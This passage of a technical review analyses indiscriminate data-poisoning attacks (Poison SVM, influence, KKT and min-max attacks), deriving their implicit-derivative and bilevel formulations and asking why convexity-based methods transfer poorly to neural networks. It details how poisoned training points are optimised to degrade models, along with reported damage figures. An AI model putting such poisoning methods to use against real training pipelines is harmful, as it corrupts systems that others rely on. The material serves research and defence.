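# Indiscriminate data poisoning of neural networks: why attacks built for convex models do not carry over directly

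## What an indiscriminate poisoning attack is, and what "convex" supplies

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The model learns from examples, such as emails labeled "spam" or "not spam", which developers often gather from sources they do not control, including web pages, user accounts and outside suppliers. Anyone who can add examples to this data has some influence over what the model learns. An indiscriminate attacker uses that influence to make the model worse on ordinary inputs of every kind. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) likens this to a denial-of-service attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies it as "availability poisoning" and gives an early example from spam filtering. Researchers wrote spam emails full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them marked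 more legitimate mail as spam.

Researchers designed the best-known indiscriminate attacks for simple models, especially support vector machines, where a small amount of poisoned data can do a lot of damage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data, even though the defender was screening out suspicious-looking examples. Neural networks have proved harder to damage this way. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) attributes this to the computation required and to formulations tied to convexity, a property that the training of a support vector machine has and the training of a neural network lacks. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because convexity supplies several separate guarantees and different attacks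 depend on different ones.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The defender starts with a clean training set, $D_c$. The attacker adds a set of poisoned examples, $D_p$, but cannot change or delete anything in $D_c$. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that real systems constantly collect new reviews and user feedback, whereas altering stored records would require a break-in. The defender then trains on both sets.

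The size of the attack is the poison fraction ε, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. With 60,000 clean images, ε = 3% means 1,800 poisoned images. At ε = 1, poisoned images make up half of the final training set. The usual measure of damage is the accuracy drop in percentage points, which is test accuracy after training on clean data alone minus test accuracy after retraining on clean and poisoned data together.

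Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data and can draw further samples from the same source. Koh and colleagues also give the attacker the test set. This is deliberately generous, since a defence ought to hold even against a well-informed attacker. An attacker who has the data but does not know the model has cruder options, mainly label flipping, which means copying a clean example and giving it a wrong label. NIST warns that label flipping may require poisoning a large share of the training data before it degrades a model overall.

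A targeted attacker, by contrast, wants the model to misclassify one or a few particular inputs. A backdoor attacker plants a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, so that the model misclassifies any input containing it. Ordinary accuracy can stay high under either attack. In one synthetic test in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), the trigger worked 92% of the time at a poison fraction of 5%, while accuracy on clean inputs remained at 93%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating label flipping as the standard way to study overall degradation and backdoors as the hidden threat.

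"Unlearnable examples" look closer to indiscriminate poisoning, because the trained model does badly on everything. But whoever makes them perturbs the existing data, often all of it, typically to stop other people from training on it. Lu and colleagues tried one such method on a standard image network with 95% clean accuracy. Accuracy was still 87% with 80% of the training images perturbed, but fell to 20% with all of them perturbed. An attacker who can only add points can never poison the whole training set, because the clean data is still there for the model to learn from.

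Large networks may make this worse for the attacker. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that a deep network can memorise poisoned samples without doing much worse on harmless ones, which they say helps attackers plant dormant behaviour. The same capacity presumably hinders an indiscriminate attacker, whose attack fails if the network memorises the poison and still gets ordinary inputs right.

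### An optimisation inside an optimisation

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, written together as a vector $w$. A loss function $L(D, w)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ fits the examples in $D$, and training searches for a $w$ with low loss. This is usually done by gradient descent, which uses the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter, to take repeated small steps downhill. It stops where the gradient is zero. Such a $w$ is called a stationary point, and it may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle (a point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others).

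The attacker wants a high loss on ordinary data. Let $D_v$ be a validation set, a sample of ordinary examples that stands in for the test data. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w_*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_* \in \arg\min_w L(D_c \cup D_p,\, w), \qquad |D_p| = \varepsilon\,|D_c|.$$

This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation has the defender's training run as a constraint. The notation $\arg\min$ means the set of parameters at which the training loss is lowest.

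The difficulty is visible in the formula. The quantity that the attacker maximises, $L(D_v, w_*)$, does not contain $D_p$ at all. The validation examples are clean, and the poison can affect their loss only by changing the $w_*$ that training produces. If the attacker holds $w$ fixed and asks which way to move a poisoned point, the answer is a gradient of zero. The useful gradient has to go through training, by the chain rule:

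$$\frac{\partial L(D_v,w_*)}{\partial D_p} \;=\; \frac{\partial L(D_v,w_*)}{\partial w_*}\;\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial w_*$ is an ordinary gradient that any machine-learning library can compute. The factor $\partial w_*/\partial D_p$, the implicit derivative, is the rate at which the finished model changes when a training point changes, and it is much harder to compute. Trial and error doesn't avoid this difficulty, because each candidate $D_p$ would require a complete training run. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) observes that the early attacks required an exact solution of the inner problem, which is reasonable for classical models but much less so for neural networks.

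When people call these attacks "convex", they mean that the defender's training problem is convex. The attacker's problem is non-convex, even against the simplest classifier. Biggio and colleagues say that their objective is non-convex and settle for a good local maximum. Steinhardt and colleagues report in a footnote that another group published a claim of convexity for its attack and later conceded that it was wrong.

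### Models with one valley and models with many

Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's features, $w\cdot x$, and predicts the class from its sign. The product $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is correct and large when it is correct by a wide margin. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w\cdot x)$, is zero when this product is at least 1 and increases linearly as the product falls below 1. A support vector machine (SVM) minimises the average hinge loss plus a regularisation term, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, which penalises large parameters. Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, a smooth curve with a similar shape.

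The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as $w$ moves. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write it out. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $n$ training examples,

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(w\cdot x_i)\,\sigma(-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

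The curvature of the loss along any direction $v$ in parameter space, $v^\top H v$, is an average of terms $\sigma(w\cdot x_i)\,\sigma(-w\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)^2$. None of these terms can be negative, whatever $w$ is, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. A regularisation term adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the minimum is a single point rather than a flat region.

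A neural network passes its input through several layers, each of which takes weighted sums and then applies a simple non-linear function. Its loss may be the same one that logistic regression uses, but its output is no longer linear in the parameters, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. For example, if a toy network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $abx$, its squared error on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ is $(ab-1)^2$. This loss is zero everywhere on the curve $ab = 1$, including at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Halfway between those two minima, at $(0,0)$, the loss is 1. If the loss were convex, that midpoint would also be a minimum.

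Convexity here concerns the loss as a function of $w$. The boundaries between classes can still be curved. Biggio and colleagues also attack SVMs with curved boundaries, whose training problem is convex.

### The separate guarantees

In a convex problem every stationary point is a global minimum, because a convex function lies on or above all of its tangents, $L(v) \ge L(w) + \nabla L(w)\cdot(v - w)$, so where the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is zero no other $v$ can do better. An attacker who wants training to end at $w$ can therefore check whether the gradient is zero there, which is easier than predicting where training will end. This check fails in the toy network. The gradient of $(ab-1)^2$ is zero at $(0,0)$, but the point is a saddle, and gradient descent from almost any nearby start will leave it. An attacker would achieve very little by making the gradient zero at such a point.

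Strict convexity, which rules out flat stretches, also guarantees that there is at most one minimum. If the minimum has positive curvature in every direction, it moves smoothly when the data changes. Koh and Liang assume this condition, a positive definite Hessian, along with a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss. For example, when one number is fitted to a list of $n$ numbers by squared error, the minimiser is the mean, and shifting one entry by $\delta$ shifts the mean by $\delta/n$. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee smooth movement. The function $w^4/4 - xw$ is strictly convex in $w$ and its only minimum is at $w = x^{1/3}$, but at $x = 0$ that minimum moves infinitely fast as $x$ changes, because the curvature there is zero. Regularisation removes this problem.

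The SVM meets the condition only piecewise, because the hinge loss has a kink. Biggio and colleagues get a smooth response as long as no training example moves between the groups that lie on the margin, inside it or safely beyond it. The toy network has a more serious problem. At the minimum $(1,1)$, all four entries of the Hessian are 2, so the curvature along the direction $(1,-1)$ is zero. This minimum lies on a whole curve of minima, so where it moves when the data shifts is undefined unless we specify where training started and how it ran.

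The remaining guarantee concerns the order of play. Suppose attacker and defender contest the same loss, which the attacker wants high and the defender wants low. Moving second is never worse for the defender and is generally better. For example, let the attacker pick $x = -1$ or $x = +1$ and the defender pick $w$, with loss $(w-x)^2$. If the defender moves second, it copies $x$ and the loss is 0. If it moves first, its best choice is $w = 0$, and the loss is 1. Now let the attacker use many points, half at each value, and average the loss over them. Even moving second, the defender can do no better than $w = 0$ and a loss of 1, the same as when it moves first, so "max min" can be swapped for "min max". This requires a loss that is convex in $w$ and an attacker who can spread poison over several points. If the defender may choose only $w = -1$ or $w = +1$, a crude stand-in for a loss with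 two separate valleys, the same half-and-half poison gives a loss of 2 when the defender moves second, but moving first gives a loss of 4 because the attacker can then put every point at the opposite value.

The min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues uses this swap, which also yields an upper limit on the damage any attacker could do under their assumptions. They note that without convexity the procedure might still generate meaningful attacks, but the upper limit would no longer hold, because an attacker could try to steer training into a bad local minimum. So although non-convexity takes away the attacker's shortcuts, in principle it also gives the attacker a way to do harm that a convex model does not allow.

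### Two classes, and the data

Several of the original attacks handle only two classes, a restriction unrelated to convexity. SVMs and logistic regression both have versions for many classes, and training remains convex. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) includes a poisoning experiment with a linear model on ten classes, 45,000 training images and a strongly convex training problem, although the attacker there perturbs existing images and adds none. Having two classes makes label flipping simpler because each example has only one wrong label, whereas with ten classes an attacker has to search over nine wrong labels or guess.

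The experiments on these attacks mostly use a few small datasets:

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in ten classes.
- MNIST-1-7 keeps only the ones and sevens, which leaves 13,007 training and 2,163 test images; an SVM trained on clean data gets 0.7% of the test images wrong.
- Dogfish is a dog-or-fish task with 1,800 training and 600 test images, each reduced to 2,048 numbers by an existing neural network.
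- Enron is a spam-or-not task with 4,137 training emails, which the classifier sees as word counts.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images, in ten classes.

Dogfish needs some care. A neural network produced its features, but the model under attack is an SVM on top of them, and the training of that SVM is convex. A successful attack on Dogfish is thus no evidence that the same attack would work on a network that learns its own features. (Lu and colleagues list the dog-or-fish task as a subset of CIFAR-10, which looks like a slip, as CIFAR-10 has no fish class.)

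Lu and colleagues found that the Poison SVM attack of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov became less effective as the training set grew when the poison fraction was fixed at 3%. The original MNIST experiments with that attack used 100 training images at a time.

### The limits on record

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) presents the newest of the four attacks. The table lists the limits that Lu and colleagues state for each attack. "KKT" stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which generalize the rule that the gradient is zero at an optimum.

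| Attack | How it works, in a clause | Convex models only? | Two classes only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison SVM (Biggio and colleagues) | moves a poisoned point in the direction that raises validation loss | yes | yes |
| KKT (Koh and colleagues) | fixes a harmful model first, then looks for poison that makes its training gradient zero | yes | yes |
| Min-max (Steinhardt and colleagues) | maximises training loss in place of validation loss | yes | no |
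| Model-targeted (Suya and colleagues) | adds points one by one to pull training towards a harmful model fixed in advance | yes | no |

The "yes" entries do not all mean the same thing. Lu and colleagues modified the min-max attack to run on neural networks, so "convex only" in that row cannot mean that the procedure is undefined for other models. For the KKT attack, they say in their appendix that the search quickly becomes infeasible with many classes, which is a computational limit, and Suya and colleagues also say that it scales badly. Koh and colleagues write that their ideas generalise beyond two classes, and they extend part of their theory to a multi-class SVM. "Only" may therefore mean that some step in the derivation becomes false, which is a limit of principle, or that the step stays valid but takes too much computation or has not been coded, which are limits of implementation.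 Which limit applies differs between attacks, and identifying it requires finding the exact step where each derivation uses one of the guarantees above.

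## How a trained model moves when one poisoned point moves: Poison SVM and influence attacks

The most direct approach to the bilevel problem is gradient ascent. The attacker starts with some poisoned points and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that raises the validation loss of the retrained model. Poison SVM and the influence attack both work this way, so they both need the implicit derivative, which they derive using the same calculus.

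### Differentiating the condition that training has stopped

Let $n$ be the number of training points, clean and poisoned together, and let $\ell(x,y;w)$ be the loss on one example, with any regularisation folded in. Take one poisoned point $x_p$ with label $y_p$ and hold all the other data still. If training has reached a stationary point, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\nabla_w\,\ell(x_i,y_i;w_*) = 0.$$

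When $x_p$ moves a little, $w_*$ has to move as well to keep this sum at zero. The poisoned point appears in only one term of the sum, while $w_*$ appears in all of them. Differentiating with respect to $x_p$ therefore gives

$$H\,\frac{dw_*}{dx_p} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(x_p,y_p;w_*)}{\partial w\,\partial x_p} \;=\; 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. The mixed second derivative is the rate at which the poisoned point's own pull on the parameters changes as the point moves. Solving for the implicit derivative and chaining it with the validation gradient gives

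$$\frac{dw_*}{dx_p} = -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}, \qquad \frac{dL(D_v,w_*)}{dx_p} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_w L(D_v,w_*)^{\top} H^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}.$$

The attacker can compute everything on the right at the current trained model, and so can find the best direction without retraining for each candidate move. Koh and Liang include the factor $1/n$, while Koh and colleagues leave it out, which changes the length of a step but not its direction. We can check the formula on the earlier example of fitting one number to a list by squared error, with $\ell = \frac12(w-x)^2$. Here $H = 1$ and the mixed derivative is $-1$, so the fitted mean moves at rate $1/n$, as it should.

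Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. In a direction where the data vary little, the training loss is nearly flat, so a small gradient from one point moves the parameters a long way. They also show that in logistic regression a point with a high training loss has more influence, so outliers can dominate the model. An attacker can exploit both effects.

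This calculation relies on the implicit function theorem, which needs a smooth gradient and an invertible Hessian at $w_*$. These conditions are local, so the derivative does not require a convex loss. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) applies the theorem to models that need not be convex. It shows that where the regularised Hessian is positive definite at a stationary point, one smooth branch of stationary points passes through that point, and the inverse of that Hessian gives the response to a change in a training label. Convexity adds the assurance that a defender who retrains from scratch will land on that branch rather than at another minimum.

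### Poison SVM: a derivative that holds between kinks

The hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink, and the kink is at the margin, where the most important training points lie. Biggio and colleagues get round this with another description of the trained SVM. Its score for an input $x$ is a weighted sum over the training points,

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,y_j\,(x_j\cdot x) + b,$$

where $b$ is an offset and training gives each point a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and a cap $C$. The weight depends on where the point lies:

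- Margin points lie exactly on the margin, with $y\,f(x) = 1$, and have weights between 0 and $C$.
- Error points lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and have weight $C$.
- Reserve points lie safely beyond the margin and have weight 0.

When the poisoned point moves by a tiny amount, the error points stay at $C$ and the reserve points stay at 0. Only $b$ and the weights of the margin points adjust. They have to keep every margin point exactly on the margin, and they have to keep $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j$ at zero, which is another condition for an SVM optimum. This gives as many linear equations as unknowns. Writing $s$ for the margin points and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$, the solution is

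$$\begin{pmatrix} db/dx_p \\ d\alpha_s/dx_p \end{pmatrix} = -\,\alpha_p \begin{pmatrix} 0 & y_s^{\top} \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ dQ_{sp}/dx_p \end{pmatrix}.$$

This has the same form as the general formula, an inverse matrix times the change in the poisoned point's pull. The matrix has just one row per margin point, plus one for the offset. The formula uses the data only through dot products, so the attack also works when a kernel (another measure of similarity) replaces the dot product to give a curved boundary between the classes.

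The formula holds only while no point changes group. If a reserve point reaches the margin, its equation is added to the system and the derivative can jump. Biggio and colleagues had no good way to calculate how far the poisoned point can move before that happens, so they take many small steps of fixed length. After each step they update the SVM with an incremental method that reuses the previous solution. They also have to keep the poisoned point from becoming a reserve point, because then $\alpha_p = 0$, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. They flip the point's label at the start and keep it fixed after that. With a linear SVM they must also limit how far the point can move, because otherwise the validation error has no upper bound.

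"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests the attack on three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. Each linear SVM learned from 100 training images, and the attacker used 500 validation images. In the runs shown, a single poisoned image (ε = 1%) raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a random label flip, and the final error was well above what the flip alone had caused, so the gradient contributed. During the attack, the foot of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, and the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8. As the attack added more points, the average error rose steadily, though it varied a lot between runs.

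### The influence attack and its smoothed hinge

Koh and Liang use the full Hessian, so their version needs no margin points and applies to any model with a smooth loss. Koh and colleagues then built an indiscriminate attack on it, aimed at SVMs whose owner first filters out anomalous examples. The kink in the SVM's hinge loss again causes problems, but different ones. The loss is linear on either side of the kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere else. The Hessian then contains only the regularisation term and omits the clean data's effect on how far the parameters move. If a poisoned point already has zero hinge loss, its gradient is also zero, so the attack can't update it.

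Their remedy, borrowed from Koh and Liang, is to compute the gradient with a rounded version of the hinge,

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(w;x,y) = \delta\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{(1 - y\,w\cdot x)/\delta}\right).$$

As δ shrinks, this smooth loss approaches the hinge loss, but it has derivatives of every order for any positive δ. Its curvature is concentrated near the margin, so the margin points regain the role they have in Poison SVM.

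The attack also saves work by using only two distinct poisoned points, one per class, each copied many times. Koh and colleagues prove that, against a two-class SVM or logistic regression, this can be as effective as using more distinct points, provided that the region of allowed points is convex for each class, though the number of copies may have to be fractional. In each round the attacker retrains the model, computes $\nabla_w L^{\top}H^{-1}$ once, moves both points, and pulls them back into the region the filters accept.

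On the Enron spam data, the attack raised the test error from 3% to 13% at ε = 1% and to 21% at ε = 3% (23% according to the caption of the paper's plot). A basic version, which lacked the smoothed hinge, the two-point trick and a better way of rounding to whole word counts, never raised the error above 10%. On Dogfish the full attack raised the error from 1% to 8% at ε = 3%, and on MNIST-1-7 it had hardly any effect. Poison SVM raised the error on digits far more, but its target had no filters and very little training data, so the two results are not comparable.

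The attack was slow even on these convex models. It took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron using a graphics processor, while another attack in the same paper took 27 seconds without one. Koh and colleagues did not run the influence attack on their largest dataset, 25,000 film reviews, because it would have taken too long.

### A network with two weights

The toy network from the previous section, which predicts $abx$ and learns from the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, shows what happens to the derivation once the model has layers. This time let the loss be half the squared error, $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ is still a minimum, so $w_*$ is not a function of the data. At $a = b = 1$ the Hessian is

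$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse.

Suppose that the label $y$ now changes slightly. Differentiating the stationarity condition gives the same equation twice,

$$\frac{da}{dy} + \frac{db}{dy} = 1.$$

The pair of rates could be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(\frac12,\frac12)$ or any other pair that sums to 1, so the condition does not determine the parameter derivatives. But the model's prediction at $x = 1$ is the product $ab$, and at $a = b = 1$ that product changes at rate $da/dy + db/dy$, which is always 1. The rate is also determined when the input moves instead of the label. Training keeps $abx = 1$, so the product changes at rate $-1$ as $x$ increases from 1. The attacker wants to change the predictions, not the parameters themselves, so the missing inverse is not a problem in this network.

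The usual repair is damping, which means adding a small number λ to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it. Here damping gives a rate of $1/(2+\lambda)$ for each weight and $2/(2+\lambda)$ for the product. With λ = 0.001, the product's rate is 0.9995, which is close enough to 1.

As λ shrinks, the weights' rates approach $(\frac12,\frac12)$. Gradient descent with very small steps would give the same answer, because it keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant and so weights that start equal and positive stay equal. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for changes in the weight given to a training example. They differentiate through the training run and show that, without convexity, the derivative converges to the classical formula with a pseudoinverse (which inverts the Hessian only in the directions where it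 has curvature), plus a component along the flat directions. The assumptions include shrinking step sizes and convergence to a local minimum. If training converges to a saddle, they expect the derivative to diverge.

In a real network, unlike the toy, the component along the flat directions can affect predictions. The toy's prediction on any input depends on $ab$ alone, so sliding along the curve of minima changes nothing. Now give the model a third weight $c$, so that it predicts $abx_1 + cx_2$, and suppose that $x_2$ is zero throughout the training data. Stationarity then places no condition on $c$, although $c$ affects every validation example with a non-zero $x_2$. In that model the validation derivative is undefined too, unless we know how training started. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested a network trained to predict the strength of concrete and found that its predictions hardly depended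 on the flat directions. Late in training, the classical formula's estimates had a correlation of about 90% with those from differentiating through the run. These results are reassuring, but they come from one small regression task.

Even when the Hessian is invertible, the formula may not describe how the trained model moves. In the toy example, the Hessian is invertible at the saddle $(0,0)$, and the formula correctly gives a derivative of zero there because the point stays stationary whatever the label is. But training will almost never end at that saddle.

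Redundant coordinates also occur in SVMs. If two identical examples lie on the margin, the matrix in Poison SVM's formula has two equal rows and therefore no inverse. This happens because training can split the weight between the copies in any way, though the boundary is still unique. Removing duplicates would fix this in an SVM, but in a network the redundancy comes from the layers.

### Unfinished training, large matrices and ten labels

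The derivation assumes that the training gradient is zero, but people often stop training a network before it gets there. Resuming training then changes the model even when the data have not changed, and this drift can obscure the effect of one point. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the drift by giving a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, two more passes through the same data. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points, but the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that at the parameters where modern networks usually stop, the Hessian is singular or has negative eigenvalues, and the classical formula is undefined.

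The size of the matrix is a separate obstacle. Inverting the Hessian of a model with $d$ parameters takes on the order of $nd^2 + d^3$ operations. The ImageNet network had 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. They find $H^{-1}v$ by searching for the $t$ that minimises $\frac12 t^{\top}Ht - v^{\top}t$, using products of the Hessian and a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. This makes the computation manageable but again requires positive curvature. If $H$ has even one negative eigenvalue, the expression has no minimum, and the attacker has to add enough damping to outweigh the negative curvature. The attacker also has to repeat this computation at every step, in addition to retraining the network.

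The same derivative applies with any number of classes, and Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. But labels are discrete, so the attacker cannot use a gradient to improve them. Both attacks fix the labels at the start, and with more than two classes the attacker needs another way to choose among the wrong labels. Biggio and colleagues point to a more practical limit, which applies even with two classes. In many systems, trusted people assign the labels, so the attacker cannot choose them at all.

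### How far to trust the formula in a deep network

Outside security, researchers use the same formula to estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing. They call the estimates influence functions and usually test them by deleting an example, retraining, and comparing the result with the estimate. These tests are relevant to poisoning attacks because an attacker also needs to predict the outcome of retraining.

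Basu and colleagues started with a network small enough to invert its Hessian exactly. When they trained it with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the estimated and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means they rank the examples identically. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15. On CIFAR-10 they were higher, around 0.6 for several deep networks, some of which did better without weight decay. The results support the paper's description of influence estimates as "fragile", but they don't show that the estimates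 are useless.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that three differences accounted for most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining, across all the tasks it tested. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the current weights. Damping amounts to a penalty on moving away from those weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't have. If the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. The errors from treating the response as linear and from solving the linear system approximately were much smaller.

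They then wrote down a problem that the usual estimates do solve well. Let $\hat w$ be the trained parameters, $f_w(x)$ the network's output and $z$ the example to remove, with weight $s$. The "proximal Bregman response" is the minimiser of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f_w(x_i),\,f_{\hat w}(x_i)\big)\;-\;s\,\ell(z;w)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-\hat w\|^2 .$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved from its present value. When the loss is half the squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. With $s = 0$ the minimiser is $\hat w$, no matter how early training stopped. The matching estimate replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which drops the part of the curvature that can be negative, and adds damping so that an inverse always exists.

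Bae and colleagues trained the networks on a tenth of MNIST and deleted 20 examples, one at a time. For each network, the table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the "true" change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
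| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These are Pearson correlations. Some of the rank correlations in the last column are lower, including 0.52 for LeNet. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

Later work has mostly accepted this. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the new definition for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its estimates with the proximal response rather than with retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents the reformulation as a classical remedy. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) does not use the inverse Hessian. It samples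 many parameter settings near the trained one and uses covariances across the samples, which still work when there are flat directions. When the Hessian is invertible, the result approaches the classical formula.

The different question may suit someone who wants to know which examples shaped an existing model. Its use for indiscriminate poisoning seems doubtful, although Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among its applications. The defender in the bilevel problem retrains, often from scratch, and the proximal response penalises the large changes in the model's predictions that the attacker wants. The size of the attack also matters, because an attacker at ε = 3% moves a whole group of points together. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the straight-line error rose sharply, and so did the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the current weights.

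The poor correlations may understate how well an influence attack would work on a network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that tests which delete one example are "not broken, just noisy". Two training runs on identical data give different networks, and deleting one example out of thousands changes the outcome by less than the difference between runs. The formula can therefore be right about the average change and still correlate badly with any single run. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) had already re-examined how researchers validate the estimates and, according to *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), attributed part of the fragility to the design of the tests. Hundreds of poisoned points should have an effect that stands out from the noise. Gradient ascent also needs only a direction that raises the loss more often than not, since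 the attacker can retrain and check.

### What belongs to the SVM and what does not

Poison SVM, as Biggio and colleagues wrote it, applies more narrowly than Lu and colleagues' label "convex" suggests. The sorting into margin, error and reserve points, the small matrix and the low-computation update after each step all depend on the hinge loss. They would not carry over even to logistic regression, which is convex but has no margin points in this sense.

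The underlying method, differentiating the stationarity condition and chaining the result with the validation gradient, applies much more widely. It is valid at any minimum with an invertible Hessian, and sometimes works with a pseudoinverse when the Hessian is not invertible. In a network, that local derivative is no longer tied to the model the defender gets after retraining. Damping cannot fix this, because it makes the Hessian invertible without affecting which minimum the next training run finds. Methods that differentiate through the training run address the problem more directly, because they follow the path that training took. The restriction to two classes is the least justified, because it concerns only the choice of label, which the attacker makes before computing any gradient.

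## Training loss in place of test loss: the min-max attack

Poison SVM and the influence attack both require working out how the trained model changes when a poisoned point moves, which is hard to determine for a neural network. The min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues avoids this calculation. The attacker maximises the training loss, which includes the poisoned points directly, and relies on the test loss rising with it. Lu and colleagues call this the zero-sum reduction, because the attacker now maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises. When the loss is convex, the computation also gives an upper limit on the damage that any attacker could do. The attack has two problems with neural networks. One is due to non-convexity, and the other, which can also affect convex models, comes from using training loss as the objective.

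### From test loss to training loss

The defender in this setting filters the data before training, discarding any point outside a feasible set $F$. Let $n$ now count the clean points alone, and let $\ell(x,y;w)$ be the loss on one example, which is never negative. The average loss on the clean training data is

$$C(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(x,y;w).$$

The argument starts from the premise that the model's test loss is close to $C(w)$. If so, an attacker cannot raise the test loss without also raising the loss on the clean training data. For a regularised linear model this follows from a standard result in learning theory. Suppose the parameter vector has length at most ρ and the inputs have length at most $R$. Then, with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of the clean data, the gap between test loss and $C(w)$ is at most

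$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

This limit holds for every allowed $w$ at once, so it also covers any model the attacker induces. With the 13,007 training images of MNIST-1-7 and δ = 5%, the bracket is about 0.028, so the limit is useful as long as ρR is small.

The next premise is simple arithmetic. Because no loss is negative, adding the loss on the poisoned points can only increase the total:

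$$C(w) \;\le\; C(w) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(x,y;w).$$

The two sides differ by exactly the loss on the poison, which is ε times the average loss per poison point. If the trained model fits the poison well, the two sides are nearly equal.

The last premise is that the filter removes little that matters from the clean data, so the analysis can treat the defender as training on all of $D_c$. Steinhardt and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on two assumptions, this one and the closeness of test and training loss.

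Together, the premises put the worst possible test loss at no more than approximately

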